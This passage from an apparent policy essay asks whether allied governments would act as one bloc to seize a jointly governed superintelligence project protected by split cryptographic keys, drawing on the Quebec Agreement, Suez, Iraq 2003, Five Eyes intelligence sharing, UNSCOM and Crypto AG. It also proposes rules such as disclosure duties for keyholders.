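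Aarne and Petrie roughly calculate when the threat of retaliation could hold together an agreement between two sides. In their example, each side values winning an AI race about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and the first to break the agreement would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. Both sides could then have enough reason to keep the agreement if they also see at least a 10 per cent chance that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe. The result depends heavily on how much each side values winning, and a government that expected AI to give it lasting control over its rivals might value winning far more than the example assumes.

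Retaliation also has to come before the bloc is too strong to fear it. Aarne and Petrie judged in 2025 that a state was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an agreement, so a rival that notices quickly has some time to respond. But the threat of retaliation works by making war more likely, and a rival could mistake an ordinary training run for the start of a seizure. A rival that holds a key inside the project can stop the machines without threatening a strike.

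### When the rivals make a deal

A rival can be relied on to refuse to cooperate with the bloc only while the bloc's success would hurt it. If the bloc offered it an equal share of control, both might gain at the expense of every other country. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The treaty allowed them and three other states to keep nuclear weapons while asking everyone else to give up the option of acquiring them. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory.

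Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give the United States and China a similar position. Other countries could join, and the two could invite some of them to the council's discussions, but at first only the United States and China could vote there. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to negotiate for a place. They defend a small council because it can act quickly to prevent superintelligence, but its two voting members could also agree to exempt themselves.

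Split keys might even make such a deal easier, just as they could help allies share a captured project. If the model runs only when both rivals use their keys, neither has to trust the other's promise to share power.

A third keyholder that neither side controls would make this harder, especially if it represented countries that the deal would hurt. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, as a way to persuade them to join. This would also require the bloc and its rival to get the consent of the states they planned to exclude. It would work only if the smaller states chose their keyholder themselves and most of them didn't depend on either side for defence, chips or access to AI.

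## Whether allied governments act together under pressure

A project among allies doesn't need a rival to hold a key if enough members would refuse to help with a seizure. MacAskill and Belfield expect refusals, since each government answers to its own voters and has reasons to fear the others. The opposing argument is that allies can easily make private deals and have a lot to lose by defying the country that protects them. No joint AI project has tested this, but the United States and Britain once shared control of a decisive weapon, and allied governments have often had to choose whether to join a partner's war.

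### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly merged the British atomic bomb programme with the much larger American one. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred either country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent". Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian sat on the committee that oversaw the work, but only the American and British governments could veto the bomb's use.

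Britain exercised its right once, when it agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Wilson told the committee of his government's agreement on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Both countries were fighting Japan and Churchill had no wish to object, so nobody learned what a British refusal would have done. A refusal would have been a legal and diplomatic obstacle, but it could not have physically stopped the United States, which held the bombs and needed no British code or key to use them.

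The partnership broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Minutes published by the US State Department show that the three governments' officials meant to replace the Quebec Agreement completely, but the talks stalled in April 1946. Britain wanted help with a reactor to make plutonium, but Truman replied that the promise of cooperation covered only basic science, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history.

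On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from passing atomic secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. The few British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

When a congressional committee learned of Britain's veto in May 1947, its members pressed Truman to end it. The Americans also wanted Britain's uranium, because their own programme was short of it. The two countries had been dividing new ore equally, and Britain had accumulated about 3,200 tons, far more than it could yet use. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) show Robert Lovett, the acting Secretary of State, warning that many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of Marshall aid, the American money for rebuilding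 Europe. Lovett opposed the link because he thought no British government would give up such an important asset for a sum that would hardly ease its financial crisis.

Two months later he had most of the uranium and the end of the veto without making that threat. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his remarks to Congress, Lovett (1948) recounts that the British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of uranium. The Americans told them that no Western country would be safe if a shortage held up American bomb production. The British went home to consult and came back ready to agree. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the consent clause lapsed, the United States took all the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years, and Britain ran its stockpile down to a small fraction of its former size. Britain got an exchange of information that Lovett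 described as "heavily loaded in our favor". The Canadians sat on the British side of the table but, he added, spoke up for the American position in London.

Lovett was describing a success to the legislators who had demanded it, and probably made it sound as favourable as he could. But Arneson's later history confirms the main terms, and British attempts to regain some say over the bomb went badly. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* describes a meeting in December 1950, during the Korean War, at which Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing and Truman refused. After Truman's advisers intervened, the official communiqué said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise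 from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

Britain's legal veto therefore lasted less than five years and ended by mutual consent. The loss of the uranium is a more worrying precedent for a joint AI project than the loss of the veto, because Britain could physically withhold the ore, as a founder could withhold its share of a cryptographic key. Washington couldn't use ore stored in Britain unless Britain shipped it, and Britain agreed to ship it. A founder that keeps its key share at home could likewise give it up in return for money, protection or continued access to the AI.

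The same history is evidence against counting Britain and the United States as one party, since they argued for years over reactors, ore and secrets. Exclusion pushed Britain into building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Americans resumed sharing nuclear information after Congress relaxed the law in 1958. An ally shut out of a superintelligence project might never get the chance to catch up as Britain did.

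### How often allies keep their promises

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that states kept their alliance promises about 75 per cent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. Some treaties required an ally to fight, and others only to stay neutral. Leeds, Long and Mitchell counted a case only if the war triggered the specific promise in the treaty, so a promise to help against Russia, for example, would not count in a war with France. Sabrosky, who paid less attention to the exact terms, had earlier found a rate of 27 per cent.

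Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the period to 2003 and found that allies fulfilled their commitments about 50 per cent of the time. The rate was 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards.

These differences would matter a great deal if the rates applied to seizures. MacAskill's rule lets any six of the nine founders decrypt the model, so the United States would need five of its eight partners. If each partner decided independently and joined 75 per cent of the time, at least five would join nearly nine times in ten. At 50 per cent, the United States would succeed about a third of the time, and at 22 per cent, less than one time in fifty.

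But whether a government joins an ally's war is a poor guide to whether it would join a seizure. Helping to seize a joint project means breaking an agreement, so the allies that most reliably honoured their treaties in these studies might be the most likely to refuse. On the other hand, a war kills people, is expensive and usually requires a public decision. A seizure might need only a minister's instruction to one keyholder, so governments that would never send an army might still help.

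The samples also leave out the wars that alliances prevented. An aggressor has reason to avoid countries whose allies will clearly defend them and attack those whose allies look doubtful, so the alliances tested in war tend to be the less reliable ones. NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The low rate since 1945 may therefore be a poor guide to how NATO or the Five Eyes would act. The studies do establish that governments often decide again whether to act when called on, even if they have already signed a promise to do so.

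### Suez, 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. In late October, British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, outside Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two sides. They did not tell the United States. Israel attacked on 29 October, British and French bombing began two days later, and their main landings followed on 5 and 6 November.

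The United States refused to support its two most important European allies. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the matter moved to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Of the governments now in the Five Eyes, the United States voted in favour, Canada abstained, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand voted against.

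The operation stopped mostly because of financial pressure on Britain. Traders were selling the pound, Britain was running out of dollars, and the United States would not let it borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until it agreed to withdraw. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. France had arranged its own IMF credit in October and was under less financial pressure, but its troops were under British command, so it stopped too. Britain announced its withdrawal in early December, and the IMF approved $1.3 billion in credit a week later. The Soviet Union had also threatened to use rockets, though most historians give the financial pressure more weight.

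Refusing to support Britain and France over Suez caused Washington a bitter quarrel but little other harm. The United States was also the strongest member of the alliance, and the others depended on it for dollars and oil. Suez is good evidence that a leader can stop its junior partners. It would be a useful precedent for a project that middle powers built without the United States but with American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues propose. It gives little reassurance about a project hosted by the United States, because the leader would then be the member most able to seize the AI.

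The timing is also discouraging, because the three governments planned the attack without Washington's consent and fought for about a week before stopping. A bloc that had a readable copy of the most advanced AI for a week could do a lot with it, and couldn't be relied on to delete every copy afterwards.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States initiated the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but its allies split over whether to join. Britain sent about 46,000 personnel, Australia about 2,000 and Poland about 200. Canada and New Zealand, the other Five Eyes countries, refused to take part, and NATO members were also divided.

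| Government | What it refused | What refusing cost | Effect on the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | Troops, and support for a UN resolution authorising force | Poor relations with Washington and exclusion from the main American reconstruction contracts | The United States withdrew the resolution and invaded without it |
| Canada | Troops for the invasion | President Bush postponed a visit to Ottawa, and Canadian firms were at first ineligible for the main contracts | None |
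| Turkey | Passage for about 62,000 American troops | An aid offer of about 6 billion dollars in grants, plus larger loans | The United States lost its northern front and sent the troops through Kuwait |

Turkey came closest to obstructing the invasion, because the American plan depended on its territory. Its government had asked parliament to let the troops in, and on 1 March the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. The equipment of the American division meant for the northern front was waiting on ships off the Turkish coast, and the division arrived too late for the main fighting. But the Americans had another adequate route, and Baghdad fell within three weeks of the start of the war.

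The refusals don't seem to have been disastrous. Canada became eligible for a second round of contracts within a year, and all four countries in the table kept their alliances with Washington. This is evidence that a junior ally can refuse without severe consequences. But American leaders had little reason to punish countries whose help they didn't need, and an ally that held an indispensable key might face much more pressure.

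Britain, by contrast, joined the invasion of Iraq even though the United States could have gone ahead without it. In July 2002 the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever", in a note that the Chilcot inquiry published in 2016. Days before the invasion, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said publicly that there were ways to manage without British troops. Blair joined partly because he wanted influence in Washington. A government may join a seizure of an AI project for the same reason if it believes the seizure will happen anyway.

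Allies can get round a formal veto, as NATO members did that February. Belgium, France and Germany blocked preparations to defend Turkey in case of war with Iraq, arguing that starting them would treat the war as inevitable. They could do so because NATO's main council needs unanimity. After six days the other members moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and Belgium and Germany then dropped their objections. A veto on an AI project's board is likewise of little use to a member if the others can take the same decision in another body.

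The split also shows how much can depend on a threshold. Of MacAskill's nine founders, the United States, Britain and Australia fought in the invasion, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supported it politically. Canada, New Zealand and Germany refused. If the six governments that backed the invasion had also cooperated in seizing his project, they would have had exactly enough key shares to decrypt the model, despite open opposition from the other three. With a threshold of seven, they would also have needed one of the governments that refused. But political support is a much smaller commitment than handing over a key, so all six might not have gone that far.

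### Allies and AI in 2026

In June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after the company released them. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department acted after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Anthropic called the order disproportionate but suspended both models for everyone.

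American customers were the first to regain access. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 27 June that Washington had let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms. The government lifted the remaining curbs a few days later, and The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quoted the company's promise to begin restoring access the next day. Ordinary users in Britain, Canada and Australia therefore waited longer than those firms, and belonging to the Five Eyes gave them no advantage. It is unclear from public reports whether any allied government kept separate access.

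The closest historical parallel is the McMahon Act, which also treated allies as foreigners. The recent episode lasted less than three weeks and involved a company's products, which the allies had no share in owning or governing. It is still evidence that an American government may put its own control of AI ahead of its partners' access. That should make junior allies less willing to trust Washington with their keys, although they can also see how much they could lose by angering it.

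Three months later, several allies took a public position without the United States. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release, assessment by outside experts, and possibly a new international body to verify compliance. The signatories included Canada, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Finland (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France, Japan, China and India had not signed. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) confirms that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed personally. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) notes that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology.

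The governments behind the statement coordinated easily. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask him to join, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney was also discussing AI regulation with France's Emmanuel Macron. Leaders and their aides told the reporters that they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks. Alliances evidently make it easier for members to organise against the leading state as well as in support of it.

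Four of the signatories (Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands) are founders in MacAskill's design, and four refusals would be enough to stop the other five from decrypting the model. In 2003, by contrast, only three of the nine founders opposed the invasion. But the September statement created no legal obligations and did not require these governments to give up anything Washington was offering, so signing it is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure.

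Later declarations had different groups of signatories. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, commits the leaders of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed it. The initial list, which remained open, did not include Australia, Germany, the United States or Britain. Six days later Australia and Britain joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology, without Canada or the Netherlands. The declarations don't contradict each other, so a government could reasonably have signed all of them. But treating the Five Eyes as one party because they are allies would have led to poor predictions of who signed.

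### When a refusal prevents a seizure

Canada sincerely refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but its refusal changed nothing because the invasion could proceed without it. An ally can prevent a seizure only if it has something the bloc needs and cannot replace in time. Cryptographic keys meet this condition better than territory does. American forces could go around Turkey, but five founders holding five shares of MacAskill's key can't work around a founder who withholds the sixth. If an American data centre held a readable copy of the model, however, the bloc wouldn't need the key, and every refusal would be as ineffective as Canada's.

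The ally also has to keep its key until the crisis comes. Britain negotiated away its veto and its uranium years after the agreement that gave it a say, and a patient leader could collect key shares in the same way. The British government made its concessions in a top-secret committee minute, and the public didn't learn of the wartime veto until 1954. The Turkish government was willing to let the Americans in, but it had to ask parliament in public, and parliament refused. The contrast suggests that a joint project could partly protect itself by requiring a public vote in a member's legislature before that member gives up its key, lends it or moves it abroad. The main difficulty is that the bloc could point to an emergency, real or invented, and argue that there is no time to vote.

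Whether allies count as separate parties probably depends more on how secret and fast a decision is than on whether they have a formal alliance. They have divided most clearly over public decisions with obvious downsides, such as going to war, when voters and legislatures had time to object. They are more likely to act as one when they face a common enemy and a few ministers can decide privately, as in July 1945. A decision to seize an AI project could easily be made under similar conditions.

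The cases are also a reason not to rely on a single count of the independent parties needed for a seizure. Three of the Five Eyes countries, the United States, Britain and Australia, fought together in 2003. If they acted as a bloc under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, they would need three more founders, so a seizure would require four independent parties. It would require two if all five countries acted together, and only one if Washington could persuade the 2003 supporters to follow its lead. The historical record makes each of these groupings plausible enough to design for.

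## Whether intelligence-sharing ties help plotters or expose them

Governments that disagree in public may keep working together in secret. Canada refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but Canadian officers on exchange with American and British units took part in it, and the Five Eyes intelligence services kept sharing intelligence. Plotters might likewise coordinate the seizure of a joint AI project through intelligence services without the knowledge of cabinets or parliaments. Whether allies count as one party therefore depends partly on what their services tell each other and who else learns of it.

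### How the Five Eyes partnership works

The partnership grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. In March 1946 the two countries signed an agreement, later known as UKUSA, to keep sharing signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications). Canada joined within a few years, and Australia and New Zealand became full partners in 1956. The partners exchange the messages they intercept, the codes they break and the methods they use, and they are supposed to hold back as little as possible. Britain and the United States also promised not to tell outsiders that the agreement existed, and they published its text only in 2010.

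The allies' intelligence services post staff to each other's headquarters and run some listening stations together. Americans work with Australians at Pine Gap in central Australia and with Britons at Menwith Hill in Yorkshire. An analyst in one country can often search material that another country collected.

The most important limit on sharing is originator control, which means that the service supplying a piece of intelligence decides who may see it, and a recipient has to ask before passing it on. Services also reserve some material for their own citizens. According to American press reports, the US director of national intelligence ordered in July 2025 that no information about the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine be shared with the other four members of the Five Eyes. A member sees much of what its partners collect, but can't count on seeing what they most want to hide.

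Forethought's design makes all five countries founders because of this sharing, which Belfield argued in 2024 would help them protect an AI model. Protecting a model from a determined foreign state would probably require windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and foreign relatives. AI companies were doing far less than this at the time. The Five Eyes governments already work this way and have satisfied Washington that they can keep its secrets. Governments without such ties would have to trust each other's vetting without having tested it, or spend years building that trust while spies tried to steal the model.

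This is a good reason to include the five countries if the main danger is theft by outsiders. It doesn't address what they might do together once they have joined the project.

### Who would learn of a plot

Intelligence-sharing ties give plotters encrypted lines, colleagues with security clearances, and a long habit of keeping secrets from outsiders. But they also put a partner's staff in the building, who may notice an odd request or an unfamiliar cable. Which effect matters more depends on what happens after someone becomes suspicious.

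A liaison officer sees the requests that one service makes of another, an analyst sees reports about particular targets, and a technician sees which machines connect to which. None of them would normally hear what two ministers say to each other. If one of them becomes suspicious, they would usually tell a superior, who may tell the head of the service, who may tell a minister. If that minister has already agreed to the plot, the warning stops there. To be useful, the warning has to reach a government that isn't taking part and can withhold a key or shut down a data centre, but originator control may forbid anyone to pass it on.

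Suppose that each of four partner services has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a plot. If they act independently, the chance that at least one notices is 76 per cent. But if a service that notices has only a 50 per cent chance of being willing to warn an outside member, and a willing service has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so in time, the chance of a useful warning falls to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a partnership that would probably notice a plot could still give outsiders little protection.

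Parliaments often know less than the intelligence services, and so do some heads of government. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984 to 1989, wrote in 1996 that he had learned only from a journalist's book how far his country's service had been drawn into an international network. In Germany, a parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given German intelligence to run on its systems. The government refused because Washington had not consented, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. Germany is one of the nine founders in MacAskill's design, so a German oversight committee might be refused in the same way if it asked what the country's intelligence service knew about a plot.

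Shared intelligence can also make governments' judgements less independent, even when nobody intends to deceive them. Belfield observes that Cold War secrecy prevented people from checking claims and contributed to scares such as the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. If five governments read the same mistaken report that a rival was about to steal the project's model, all five might agree to move it to an American site, and they would appear to have reached that view separately even though they had relied on one source.

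### The United Nations inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the best-documented example of an international body that relied on its members' intelligence services. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM never had its own intelligence section. Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them. According to Time, the United States provided a U-2 spy plane and its crew, at least 40 other countries contributed in some way, and Russia's contribution included a senior KGB officer.

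In 1995 a defecting Iraqi general revealed that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to their radios to find weapons would also learn about his security. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained scanners from Israel, and UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that Ekeus warned members of the Security Council early in 1997 that the eavesdropping might produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

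The United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998, when its agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automatic receivers that sent the signals by satellite to the NSA. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The NSA gave them partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material. Lippman and Gellman noted that UNSCOM still could not know whether it was getting everything relevant.

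The reasons for the takeover are disputed. American officials said that inspectors would have been in danger if the Iraqis had caught them with scanners. Ritter said that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence alone. Time reported that the British were tired of going through thousands of hours of recordings, 99 per cent of which were useless.

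American officials confirmed the main facts about this operation after first denying some of them. On 6 January 1999 a State Department spokesman said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Butler said UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that the spokesman's wording didn't rule out gaining useful information as a by-product. The next day officials acknowledged that Washington had kept intercepts that might help to destabilise Saddam. They described the intercepts as a bonus from work UNSCOM had requested, and as having little value in the end.

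Reports of a second operation are less certain. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories, and in 1996 American technicians installed radio relays to send the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up conversations between Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains why this was more serious than the scanners: the operation reportedly had nothing to do with banned weapons, and nobody had told UNSCOM. The White House admitted gathering intelligence but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

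Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, made further accusations in a book and in a PBS documentary. Former colleagues doubted many of them.

| Allegation | Who made it | Reply or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment without telling UNSCOM | Unnamed American officials | Ekeus, Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, denied knowing of it |
| Nine CIA officers on an inspection team may have organised a coup attempt in June 1996 | Ritter | His book reportedly did not prove all its claims |
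| Duelfer told Ritter to stop looking into suspected American spying | Ritter | It rests on Ritter's account of a private conversation |
| The United States used inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets in December 1998 | Ritter | Butler strongly doubted it, since Washington had many other sources |

The United States may not have been the only country to use inspectors as spies. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, had done so too. Ekeus was diplomatic at first, but in 2002 he publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections for their own ends (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002).

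By the time the stories appeared, UNSCOM had lost its access to Iraq. Saddam's government stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and never returned. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later. Vest and Madsen blamed the spying revelations for its end. David Kay, a former inspector, told PBS that Iraq's behaviour was the real problem, though he also thought Ritter's disclosures had effectively ended UNSCOM. He called its relationship with intelligence services "a bargain with the devil". The dates support Kay's explanation of why inspections stopped, but the scandal made them much harder to restart. Before inspections stopped, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported, so accepting help from intelligence services had not made it useless.

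UNSCOM's experience gives little reason to expect allied services to expose each other. Three countries decoded the recordings at first, but by the end only one did. Washington let two people see the results, both from Five Eyes countries, although UNSCOM drew on more than 40 countries. As far as the public record shows, no partner government revealed either operation. Reporters did, with help from UN officials, American officials and a disillusioned inspector. Their reporting was delayed because The Post agreed in autumn 1998 to withhold details that American officials called damaging to national security. If the report about the antennas is right, that operation stayed secret for about three years.

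The comparison is limited because the United States was using UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, not trying to take UNSCOM's property from the other members. Partners who tolerated the spying might have objected to an attempt to take property.

### The cipher company

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of the machines to let them read customers' messages. The secret lasted almost fifty years, until *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) described it using internal CIA and German histories. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines, according to The Washington Post (2020).

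The two owners disagreed about spying on allies, but this did not protect the allied governments that were using the rigged machines. The West Germans were often appalled by how eagerly the Americans spied on allies, yet they stayed in the operation for more than twenty years, took half the profits and told none of the victims. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA bought its share and continued the operation.

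Other intelligence services also knew something about the operation. According to the CIA history, in an extract reprinted by the Daily Herald, at least two countries were reading the messages, and "possibly as many as five or six". Britain received intelligence about Argentina's forces during the Falklands War. Switzerland's intelligence service knew from 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but the Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, according to SecurityWeek's report on a parliamentary inquiry. Swissinfo reports that from 2002 the Swiss could also read messages from the rigged machines.

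The Swiss case matters for proposals to give a neutral state a key. Switzerland belonged to no alliance and its government was not part of the operation, but its intelligence service cooperated with one side for years. The government later blamed a small circle of the service's leaders for keeping the secret. If a neutral country's keyholder came from such a circle, the project might have one fewer independent party than its designers thought.

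The secret partly leaked. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and an American newspaper reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but many customers kept buying them. A warning without proof may therefore change little, especially if acting on it is expensive.

### When allies watch each other or stop sharing

Allies spy on each other, which gives them some chance of discovering a plot. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had monitored the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. In 2021, the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on politicians in Germany, France, Norway and Sweden. The Danish case shows that a junior ally may help the leading one watch the rest. The Five Eyes countries, by custom, mostly avoid targeting each other, so the closest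 partners may be the least likely to catch one another this way.

Sometimes an employee leaks a partner's request. In January 2003 an NSA official asked Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, to help eavesdrop on Security Council members whose votes on Iraq were undecided. The request, sent through a trusted channel, reached Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator who objected to it and leaked it. The Observer published it on 2 March. But that was more than four weeks after the request was sent, and Gun's own government prosecuted her, though it later dropped the case.

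Services also withhold intelligence without leaving the partnership. The United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand after a dispute over nuclear ships in 1985. Canada's signals agency stopped passing certain data to its partners in 2014 because it had failed to remove details that could identify Canadians. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans and sometimes held things back. They cited the risk that Washington would use intelligence politically or in ways that violated human rights.

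The British case a month later is closer to a refusal to join a plot. CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal and didn't want to be complicit. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false, and the British government would not discuss intelligence matters. If CNN was right, a Five Eyes government can refuse to support a particular operation while cooperating on everything else, which is a reason to doubt that the partnership always acts as one party.

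The same reports also show that such a refusal may achieve little, since the strikes continued. Britain had reportedly been withholding its information for more than a month before the public learned of it, and even then it announced nothing. A government that declined to help seize an AI project might likewise withhold its own key without warning the other members.

### Rules that would change the balance

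The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. A review panel had recommended that it rely less on staff paid by governments and that its dealings with intelligence services be "one-way only", meaning that services could give inspectors information but get none back (United Nations, *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note*, 1999). The United Nations' plan (2000) made most of the staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Governments could lend unpaid experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence.

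UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, too short a time to show whether its rules would have lasted. The rules also could not stop spying from outside. Clare Short, a former British minister, said in 2004 that she had read transcripts of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's private conversations from the period before the war.

An AI project could not simply copy a ban on intelligence officers, because Belfield expects American security agencies to guard the data centres and vet the staff, and few other organisations could do it as well. A narrower ban could cover keyholders, auditors and anyone able to change the model or its hardware. It would need to include contractors and maintenance workers, because the technicians who installed UNSCOM's cameras allegedly bugged them. Following the panel's advice that the inspectors buy their own monitoring equipment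 would help for the same reason.

The project could also require staff to declare past and present work for an intelligence service in a register open to every member. A covert officer would lie, but the register would turn a tacit understanding about intelligence work into a breach, for which any member could demand a dismissal. Ritter described one such understanding to PBS, saying that Ekeus knew about the CIA team helping with inspections and that the two men never talked about it.

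A single office for intelligence makes leaks easier to trace, but whoever runs it can keep the other members ignorant. Butler and Duelfer could do this after March 1998. Two officials should therefore receive the material together, at least one of them from outside the largest bloc. Intelligence services might respond by sharing less, which would make it harder for the project to detect thieves.

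Duties to inform all members conflict with originator control, the rule that the service supplying intelligence decides who else may see it, since no service will promise to reveal its sources to a rival. The conflict is smaller if members have to disclose actions rather than intelligence. If an ally asks a keyholder to move a key, the keyholder could have to report the request to every member within an hour, without revealing the intelligence behind it. The project could also forbid moving a key or a model because of intelligence that some members have not seen. That would make it harder for a bloc's leader to collect its allies' keys by citing a secret threat. It would also slow the response to a real theft, so members would need a safe alternative, such as shutting the machines down until every member had seen the evidence.

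In the earlier example, each of four services had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a plot, a 50 per cent chance of passing on a warning if it did, and a 50 per cent chance of doing so in time. If such duties raised each of the last two chances to 80 per cent, the chance of a useful warning would rise from 27 to 57 per cent, even though no service had become better at noticing plots.

These duties should apply to governments as well as the project's staff. Sharma reported that after the Crypto inquiry, the Swiss cabinet largely accepted a set of recommendations, including one that the defence ministry be required to tell it about any joint intelligence operation involving a Swiss company. A treaty could similarly require each member's services to tell their own cabinet and a parliamentary committee about any operation involving the project. A small group determined to keep a secret could still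 break the rule, but an official who objected would have a lawful place to report the operation, which Gun believed she did not have.

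## Whether nationality quotas change whom staff obey

Katharine Gun, a British citizen working for a British agency, disobeyed Britain by leaking the American request for help in spying on Security Council members. A nationality quota, which sets the minimum or maximum share of posts for citizens of one state or group of states, would have counted her as British. Quotas protect a joint project only if such cases are rare and nationality usually predicts whom staff will obey. They also have to cover the most important posts, because a project could recruit its lawyers and economists from forty countries and still leave the model weights to engineers from two.

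International organisations have tried to balance the nationalities of their staff for about eighty years. None of them guards anything like advanced AI, but they have left good records of who got which job and poorer records of whom those people served.

### The United Nations formula

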